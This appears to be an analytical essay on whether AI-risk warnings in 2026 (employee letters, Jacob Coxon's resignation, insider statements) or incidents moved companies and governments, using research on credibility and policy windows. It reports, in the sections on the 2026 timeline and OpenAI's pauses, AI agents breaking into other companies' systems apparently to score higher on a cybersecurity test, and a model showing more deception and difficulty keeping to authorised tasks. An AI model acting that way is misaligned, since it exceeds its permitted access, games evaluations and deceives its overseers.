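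The signatories want a way to pace AI to exist in case they need it later, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. News reports sometimes described their request less accurately as a call for a slowdown. The number of signatures had reached 1,224 by the following day. thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list of names and took each company's staff size from LinkedIn.

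| Company | Signatures, 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect guide to who works where. They also understate the letter's weight, because senior people were more likely to sign. The signatories included Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. thezvi noted only one conspicuous absence, Elon Musk's xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX.

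Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, whereas Google had fought its employees over Maven. This may be less progress than it seems, because the signatories made their request to Washington and asked nothing of the companies. They did not threaten to do anything if Washington refused, and they didn't use the bargaining power they have over their employers. The reader who praised the 2023 campaign to reinstate Altman made the same objection, and predicted that the letter would have little effect on a government reluctant to share decisions about a military technology.

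The companies also had their own reasons to want a federal plan. Nolan describes an unpredictable summer in which the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and delayed OpenAI's release of another. A company in that position could reasonably prefer agreed rules that also bind its rivals. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that the employees had changed anyone's mind, though they may still be sincere.

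A better defence of addressing *Pacing the Frontier* to governments is that only they can bind every competitor at once, and that the letter asks for tools nobody had when the pause letter appeared in 2023. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the researcher John Schulman said he would also like the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought the wording was too weak, according to clause-by-clause remarks that thezvi reproduces. The opening says that a good outcome is "not guaranteed", but Soares said experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it. He also objected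 that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the replacement of humanity, and that security measures and oversight would not contain a machine that improves itself. But he welcomed the statement, especially its plain request for help.

Mowshowitz agreed that the text understates the danger but defended it, arguing that a demand to stop would have lost many signatures. He is probably right. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement also accepted a weaker text to gain signatures, but the newer text at least contains a request that someone can carry out.

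thezvi also reports a criticism from the policy analyst Tim Fist that the letter doesn't say what a slowdown would involve or give lawmakers conclusive evidence that one may be necessary. An official who agreed with the letter would still have to write the plan. The public evidence so far suggests that the letter drew attention and a stated commitment from two companies. Companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, after both the letter and the breaches, so the timing can't show which of the two mattered.

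### Resigning in public

Resigning and explaining why is one of the most believable ways for an employee to warn people, because it requires the greatest sacrifice. An employee can do this only once at a company, and afterward can't refuse to work on its next project and soon stops knowing what it is doing.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and published a series of posts on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI and blamed both companies. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon charged that Anthropic considers itself the only responsible company and is therefore racing to build superintelligence first.

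*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left. Having given up a stake in a company preparing to go public, he has little to gain commercially from frightening people about AI. This answers, in his case, the suspicion David Sacks had raised about Jack Clark, that people in the industry exaggerate the danger for commercial gain, though Coxon could still be wrong about the danger.

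Colleagues who had not resigned supported him. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. Without their support, readers might have attributed the warning to one unhappy employee who had only recently joined. Their statements also showed that employees could say this publicly without being immediately dismissed, at least at Anthropic.

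Washington reacted quickly. By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, with comments from lawmakers who don't usually play a major role in AI debates.

| Member of Congress | Reply in the first days | Already under way? |
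|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Republican | Pointed to a bill on AI's catastrophic risks that he was drafting with colleagues | Yes; the Senate majority leader had mentioned it in July |
| Ted Lieu, Democrat | Promoted a bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" | Yes, already introduced with a Republican |
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Partly; he was already campaigning against the companies |
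| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Asked for a special session of Congress on AI | No sign of it |
| Ruben Gallego, Democrat | Proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties | Partly; Lieu had privately suggested one to Democratic leaders |

Most of the named proposals therefore did not come from Coxon. His posts gave their sponsors an occasion to promote them, much as Hansen's testimony did for Senator Wirth in 1988. Luna and the other members who rarely speak about AI are better evidence that the posts themselves had an effect. These replies reached the official agenda, though mostly as promises and requests.

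Earlier resignations did not get this response. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Although Leike was much more senior than Coxon and the posts drew wide press coverage, they did not lead Congress to pass a law. Coxon used the same channel, but by September 2026 AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and NPR reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. Readers already knew of the breaches, which made Coxon's warning believable, roughly as the hot summer did for Hansen's.

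Many still did not believe the warning. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Lawmakers also lacked a reason to act immediately. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, its Republican leaders gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill, and many Democrats spoke of addressing AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Coxon took the warning to the New York City Council in October.

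## Whether the speaker matters more than the place

A famous scientist can usually get a keynote slot or a newspaper interview, and a doctoral student with the same worry usually can't. When a hearing or a letter seems to work, the people in it may therefore deserve the credit that goes to the venue. The objection has three premises:

1. Well-known people get the venues that attract the most attention.
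2. Recipients decide whether to believe a warning mainly by who gives it.
3. The same person would get about the same response anywhere else.

If all three are true, most of the differences between venues are really differences between speakers.

The attention a warning gets depends largely on who gives it. Senate committees invite chief executives, and the extinction statement of 2023 was news because of its signatories. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar pattern for ControlAI, the campaign group that briefs British parliamentarians. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a popular creator to make drew 1.6 million. But a popular creator is also a venue, with an audience that has already subscribed, so the figures can't separate the speaker's effect from the venue's. Views also measure only attention,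 the lowest level of uptake.

Jacob Coxon is the main exception. Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon before the resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, but the post announcing it passed 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Support from well-known people made further news, but it came after the post had already reached a large audience. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes the support of Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough to be made safe.

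The second and third premises are harder to judge, because speakers and venues rarely vary independently.

### Three tests of usable knowledge

David Cash and colleagues proposed a way to separate the speaker's influence from the venue's in a 2003 paper on why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They argued that decision-makers must see the advice as salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision they face, and credible if its evidence and reasoning look sound. It is legitimate if the people who produced it did so fairly, without bias and with respect for those who disagree.

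A speaker's reputation mostly helps with a warning's credibility. The venue has more influence on its relevance, because it determines who is listening, and on its legitimacy, because it determines who else gets to speak.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist tests the software that doctors use to order drugs, then gives this warning, word for word, in four places: "In 2 of 4,000 test orders, the software suggested ten times the right dose. Turn off automatic approval until the maker fixes this."

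| Setting | Relevant? | Credible? | Fairly produced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's drug-safety committee | Yes, it can turn off automatic approval today | Yes, members can read the test logs | Yes, the software's maker can reply |
| A conference of computer scientists | No, nobody there runs a hospital | Yes, the audience can follow the method | Yes |
| A dinner hosted by a rival software company | Yes, hospital managers are there | Perhaps, if the pharmacist brings the logs | No, the host profits and the maker is absent |
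| A two-minute television interview | For a few viewers | No, there is no time to explain the tests | Doubtful, since the maker may get no reply |

The pharmacist is equally expert in all four places. A famous pharmacist would do better on television, but fame would not help at the conference, where nobody can act on the warning. The example shows only that the place can matter when the speaker stays the same, and we would need evidence to know how often it does.

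In a companion paper, Cash, Clark and Alcock looked at cases including water management in the United States and El Niño forecasts in southern Africa. They found that audiences differ in how they judge the three qualities, and that improving one quality can weaken another. In the invented case, letting the software's maker review the test before the committee meets would make the process look fairer to the maker but might make the result less believable to patients.

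### Experiments on who delivers a message

Scientists often worry that recommending a policy will damage their credibility. If so, the safest warning would be one that recommends no policy. John Kotcher of George Mason University led the best-known test of this. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional climate expert, Dave Wilson. Each then saw one Facebook post by him. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos. The mildest only reported a finding, and others discussed policies, urged people to act, or backed a specific measure.

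Wilson lost credibility in only one case, when he supported building more nuclear power plants. Supporting limits on carbon dioxide from power plants did him no measurable harm, so recommending a specific policy does not in itself damage credibility. The nuclear proposal may have done so because it was controversial, or because people didn't expect it from someone worried about the climate.

Although the study was published in 2017, Kotcher's team ran it in the summer of 2014, as a co-author explains in The Conversation. It measured reactions to one post by a stranger. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but cautioned against treating them as "a green light" to say anything.

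*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by much of the same team, varied the topic as well as the recommendation. It covered flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather, with a sample of 2,453 Americans. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. The effect depended largely on whether readers thought the scientist was trying to serve the public or merely to persuade it.

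Open partisanship seems to damage trust more. In a 2023 experiment, Floyd Zhang told some Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted Nature less and were less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines.

#### AI messages

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran the most direct recent test of whether the speaker matters. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, that it harms the environment, or nothing. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a news outlet. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5.

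| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a news outlet gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message changed opinion a great deal, while the messenger made hardly any difference. Of the many outcomes they measured, only the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge differed clearly between messengers. But the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both groups were in a sense hearing from scientists. A message from an oil company might have produced a larger difference.

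*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message supporting a policy. The researchers told some of them that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which people had weak views. Readers probably care more about the source when a message threatens something they already believe.

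That may be why famous names failed to persuade some people in the summer of 2026. The message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to a script about AI as they listened. In July the script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, who most needed persuading. In August the firm replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the script became much more persuasive. Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so this is suggestive at best, but it is the only one of these tests that used famous people.

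Warnings about AI might be better received from university researchers than from other speakers. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, AI researchers at universities were among the most trusted, though one in five people trusted nobody. The institute campaigns on AI safety, but it had no obvious reason to favour academics over organisations like itself. However, *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research has unintended consequences.

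Together, the experiments count against the second premise as it applies to the public. People judge an unfamiliar claim mostly by its content, and they start to consider the source when they suspect its motives. But the participants were ordinary adults reading for a few minutes, and a minister's staff have more time to ask who is speaking and why.

### Why officials believe some warnings of war

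The best evidence on officials comes from foreign policy, where warnings are common and the recipients are few. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, in *Warning about War*, treat each warning as an attempt to persuade someone in particular. They compared the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the OSCE (a European security body). Their main cases were Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

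Christoph Meyer, one of the book's authors, argues in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that researchers may have exaggerated the quality of the warnings before such disasters and underestimated how hard it is to know whom to believe. He is disputing a view common among people who write about these disasters, that good warnings were available and leaders lacked the will to listen. After a disaster, it is easy to find the memo that was right and forget the many that were wrong. Meyer and colleagues devote their chapter on Rwanda to this hindsight bias.

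The book attributes the fate of warnings to three factors: the characteristics of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening. The third factor is the most relevant to the objection. It supports the idea that speakers matter, but because of their relationships rather than their fame. A diplomat unknown to the public can be more persuasive than a celebrity if the minister has relied on that diplomat's judgement before. Some venues also help to build such relationships. A scientist can become a legislator's trusted contact through a series of private meetings, but probably not by signing one open letter.

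Darfur is also a rare case of one speaker trying two venues. Mukesh Kapila, the UN's senior official in Sudan, spent months reporting the violence to his superiors, with little result. In March 2004 he told BBC radio that the killing resembled Rwanda's. Within three weeks Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said publicly that the world might have to take military action. This counts against the third premise, since Kapila's rank and knowledge were the same in both venues. But the timing differed, because Annan spoke on the tenth anniversary of the Rwandan genocide, when ignoring the comparison would have been unusually embarrassing.

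### Do insiders warn out of self-interest?

Suspicion of motives does the most damage to the credibility of people inside AI companies. David Sacks's complaint about Jack Clark in October 2025 was one example.

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars have to convince investors and customers that they are building something extraordinary, and warning that it could end civilisation may help them do so. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the best case for seeing such warnings as publicity, because he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He argues that a warning can be sincere and also work as advertising, with OpenAI and Anthropic both considering a trillion-dollar stock market listing. Richard Seymour makes the charge more bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), along with the familiar objection that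 talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

**Regulatory capture.** Strict rules cost a large company a small share of its revenue and could ruin a start-up. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to restrict smaller rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator much the same thing when Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack, as Fortune (2025) recounts. LeCun thought that the aim was to regulate open-source models "out of existence". (Meta released its own models openly at the time, so LeCun's employer had an interest too.)

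The usual reply to the suspicion that these warnings are self-serving is that some people gave up money to speak. *Scoop* (Mills 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any shares would have vested. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, which may have cost him $2 million. This is good evidence that these two people meant what they said, although Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, which would gain if frightening talk raised the value of the whole industry. It is little evidence that the chief executives who gave similar warnings and kept their shares were sincere.

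Alexander has a better argument about the executives. Amodei was already discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017 a policy adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI showed its executives a plan to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race between laboratories. OpenAI's president reportedly kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money. If fear had been an obvious way to raise money, he should have been more interested. But this doesn't refute Serazio's version of the charge, because someone can hold a belief for years before it becomes profitable.

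Alexander also argues that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that suggests most are not preoccupied with that threat. Both findings can be true, since a researcher can think such a disaster is 10% likely and still worry more about misinformation this year. Neither survey supports the claim that only people with shares to sell take the risk of extinction seriously.

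#### What would settle it

The two versions need different evidence. For regulatory capture, the most useful evidence is which rules companies support and who would pay for them. In 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, while Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favor it after changes, according to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog. Opposition from three of the largest companies is evidence against the idea that such companies were behind the push for safety rules.

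That leaves Anthropic, the company Sacks accuses. Amodei answered in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of training spending. Kahn (2026) reports the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Anyone can check his claim against the text of the bills Anthropic has supported. Finding out whether its lobbyists ask for the same things in private would be harder but more informative.

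Researchers could test the publicity version by looking at whether investors and customers pay more after a warning. The limited evidence suggests that alarm is poor advertising. Kahn also reports a complaint by the investor Gavin Baker that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read about AI's environmental harm said they would use AI less, by 9.3 points on a 200-point scale. This is only indirect evidence, because pollution doesn't make a product look powerful as a risk of extinction might. Internal documents from a lawsuit would be better evidence if they showed executives discussing fear as a sales strategy or privately expressing the same fear.

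Even a false charge of self-interest reduces uptake, because it makes people less likely to believe the warning. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of 1,690 adults polled in June thought the rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Motives matter less when a warning is easy to check. People could count the errors in IBM's software without trusting Joy Buolamwini's intentions. An insider's claim about an unreleased model is much harder to verify, so listeners have to judge it by who benefits.

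### What strong claims cost

Coxon's warning also shows that the same words can impress one official and put off another. Many members of Congress took it as a call to act, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to Constantin. It also failed to persuade the senior House Democrat who told Solender that extreme predictions make the speaker less credible.

This is one anonymous lawmaker's impression, but message tests point to the same conclusion about the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after they heard a strong case about AI's dangers at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, and on average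 they raised their estimates of the risk. This seems to conflict with the message tests, but the attendees had chosen to come, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and an hour of argument gives a speaker more chance to defend a startling claim than a slogan does.

Kornberg, who studied the tone of congressional testimony, thinks scientists should not hedge. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), an experiment in which AI systems passed texts along a chain, suggests that hedges may also be lost before they reach their audience. People rated the original and final versions of the texts, including a cautious one and an assertive one about artificial sweeteners. The cautious text became more assertive along the way, and readers found the final versions of both more credible and convincing, but what they intended to do did not change to match. The chain had about a hundred steps, far more than the route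 from a scientist to a senator, so the loss in practice is probably smaller.

People also drop hedges when they repeat a warning. Coxon's "could kill us all" reported what other people believed was possible, but the House Democrat took it as a prediction and called it wrong. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who backed Coxon, put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. That is still a strong claim, but people may be more likely to repeat a number than a "could", and a number lets listeners dispute the size of the risk without dismissing the speaker.

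The lawmaker had doubts about Coxon but told Solender that Congress needed to understand AI better. The lawmaker also supported creating a select committee on the subject, partly to spare the office's own staff the work of learning about it.

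## Whether warnings or accidents moved companies and governments in 2026

That House Democrat might have wanted Congress to learn about AI even without Coxon's posts. They appeared on 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked other companies, and by then its rivals had disclosed similar breaches. Perhaps the accidents were the main influence, and people listened to the warnings because of them.

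### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that a new law becomes likely when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, which he called a policy window. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them, while attention to problems rises and falls and elections change who is in charge. Governments rarely notice a problem first and then look for a solution. Windows tend to close quickly, so someone who starts drafting when one opens is probably too late.

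Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are one of the things that open policy windows. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland's examples include oil spills. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and the United States passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Congress had been considering such a law since the 1970s, but members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. The spill led to few new ideas, but it made further delay embarrassing for them.

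On this account, a scientist's warning before an accident can influence what a government eventually does, but not when. The accident supplies the third condition, a reason to act now. If the account is right, the responses of 2026 should follow accidents more closely than warnings, and the people responsible for them should cite the accidents as reasons. The responses should also draw on proposals that already existed. A response that began before any accident would be evidence against the account.

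### April to December 2026

| Month | Incidents | Warnings and their venues | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | 7 April: Anthropic discloses what its unreleased Mythos model can do to software | 29 April: American and Chinese researchers call for cooperation at a meeting held by Senator Bernie Sanders | White House asks Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos and considers a federal review of new models |
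| June | – | 4 June: Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to pause AI, in a company statement | President Trump orders officials to create the review |
| July | 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs | 28 July: joint letter by AI employees | OpenAI pauses training; Senator Mark Warner introduces a testing bill |
| August | Meta discloses a similar breach | Geoffrey Hinton speaks at the trade show Ai4 | 4 August: companies accept a voluntary federal review; OpenAI pauses some work on a new model |
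| September | Anthropic discloses another case | 8 September: Coxon's resignation posts; 16 September: advocacy groups' open letter; 28 September: Cambridge paper; 30 September: Senate hearing | Mid-month: company leaders propose a slowdown; 28 September: news that OpenAI has shelved a model; 29 September: White House accord, and a senator blocks Warner's second bill |
| October | By mid-month, Google has disclosed breaches too | 13 October: scientists' open letter on containment | US Federal Trade Commission confirms an investigation; European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic |
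| November | – | Company heads speak privately to the British prime minister | 30 November: Britain announces a cabinet committee on AI |
| December, to the 5th | – | – | 3 December: White House sets deadlines under the accord; 4 December: news of planned EU investigations |

The April disclosure is the hardest entry to classify. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic revealed that Mythos had learned to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Nothing had failed and nobody had broken in, so it wasn't strictly an incident. It was closer to a company's warning about its own product, with evidence that software makers could check. It still fits Birkland's description of a focusing event, which only has to show that worse harm is possible.

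The July disclosure is easier, since OpenAI's agents had broken into at least two companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

### Did the responses answer the warnings?

For each response, the table below takes the closest earlier warning, or the closest in time if none came earlier.

| Response | Closest warning | Did those responsible cite it? | Which came first? | Did they do what it asked? |
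|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review of new models | Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, June | Unknown, because the text is secret | The plan for a review | No, it covers testing and not pace |
| OpenAI's pause in training, July | Two employees' emails about monitoring | No, Altman cited the breach | The warning, by months | No, they wanted better monitoring |
| OpenAI's paused and shelved models | Employees' joint letter, July | No, the company cited its own tests | The warning | Only partly, as one company slowed by itself |
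| Leaders' slowdown proposals | Coxon's resignation posts, September | Not shown | The warning, though Anthropic had proposed a pause mechanism in June | Not shown |
| White House accord | Advocacy groups' letter, September | No | The warning, by 13 days | Partly, since audits are voluntary |
| Warner's blocked bill | Advocacy groups' letter, September | Not shown; a supporter cited the incidents | Warner's first bill, in July | Largely, if it had passed |
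| Federal Trade Commission's demands | None close | – | – | – |
| Planned EU investigations | Scientists' letter on containment, October | No, reports point to the breaches | About the same time | No, they would enforce an existing law |

No one responsible for these decisions is known to have cited a scientist's warning as the reason, whereas European leaders read the extinction statement aloud in 2023. The absence of such statements is only weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, because companies seldom want to credit their critics, and citing an accident is less embarrassing than admitting they were wrong.

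### The federal review of new models

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety reporting on his first day back in office, but in spring 2026 his White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes the request to worries that the model's hacking skills might reach the wrong people and that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. In early May newspapers reported that the administration was considering an order to review new models before release. The newsletter Superintelligence, summarising those reports, names Mythos as the catalyst.

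Trump gave the order in June, and the leading companies accepted the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August, two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials had spent two months on the framework, so they started before OpenAI disclosed anything, although the timing alone suggests a reaction to the breach.

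The framework's known terms also fit Mythos better than the breach. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, officials encouraged companies not to submit a model until it was close to release, and a company's own staff could not use the model once it was submitted. The researcher John Schulman pointed out that companies might then run earlier and less safe versions internally. Such a rule may protect the public from a dangerous release, but it does little about a model that misbehaves inside a company's tests, as happened in July.

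A June dispute between the White House and Anthropic over another model, Claude Fable, may also have contributed to the framework. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that the two sides began working on shared measures of how serious a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) is. The framework's origins therefore include a company's disclosure and possibly the Fable dispute, but no accident like July's. If Mythos counts as a warning, it is the best example of one that moved the US government in 2026. It reached officials directly, they could check it, and they had not been planning to act before it.

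Unlike other calls that spring, though, the warning came with a demonstration. On 29 April Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to ask for international cooperation on AI safety (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*), but the review that followed was purely national.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models. The accident is enough to explain this response.

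Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August, introduced new safety practices and slowed the release of Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its preparedness framework, which defines how dangerous a model can be before special measures apply. Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety work.

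The stated reason was therefore a test result and a threshold. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. OpenAI had in effect turned a warning into a rule for later use, which is one way to prompt action without waiting for an accident. But a company can change a rule it wrote itself, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

Anthropic faced much the same public warnings and similar accidents but made the opposite decision a few days earlier. Although it had also disclosed breaches, and a larger share of its staff had signed the July letter, it argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

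Losing staff may have been a greater risk for OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior people had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, though they may have left for other reasons.

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper described more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. The July breach probably influenced how OpenAI judged these results, because it must have made such difficulty look much worse. Shelving the model was a change in practice, but the delay was short. By 17 November the research group Epoch AI was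 reporting scores for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The leaders' slowdown proposals

In the week after Coxon's posts, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discussed on 14 September. The next day, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) noted that some prominent leaders were asking for stronger government oversight.

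Coxon's resignation is more likely to have prompted the leaders to speak than the breach, which was by then nearly eight weeks old. But Coxon can't have given them the idea of a slowdown. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, when it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In late July Altman said he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to word the employees' letter. The resignation more plausibly made it awkward for the leaders to stay quiet that week.

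### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Super intelligence is the administration's new name for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have:

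- internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. That clause follows directly from the summer's disclosures.

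The signatories accepted no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The text does not rule out later laws.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the White House said that the companies would set up the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, but the accord remains voluntary and has no set penalty for missing a deadline.

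The accord differs greatly from what AI employees had asked for two months earlier. They wanted the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research, because no company or country would slow down alone. The accord covers six American companies and does not address the pace of research. Each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, so competitors and foreign governments have no new way to find out whether the company is holding back. Signing therefore would not weaken a worried executive's reason to keep racing.

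Washington did take some steps with China. Axios reported that after a summit in September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) later reported a less cooperative position, but in November Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. These talks are closer to the employees' request than the accord is, but neither government has announced a tool for slowing anything down.

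The accord's proposals were years old. The pause letter of March 2023 proposed independent audits, and so did Altman in the Senate two months later. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". The White House adopted the audits but did not make them mandatory. This fits Kingdon's account well, with the addition that several proposals are usually available when a policy window opens, and the people in power can choose the one that burdens them least.

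### The bill that Cruz blocked

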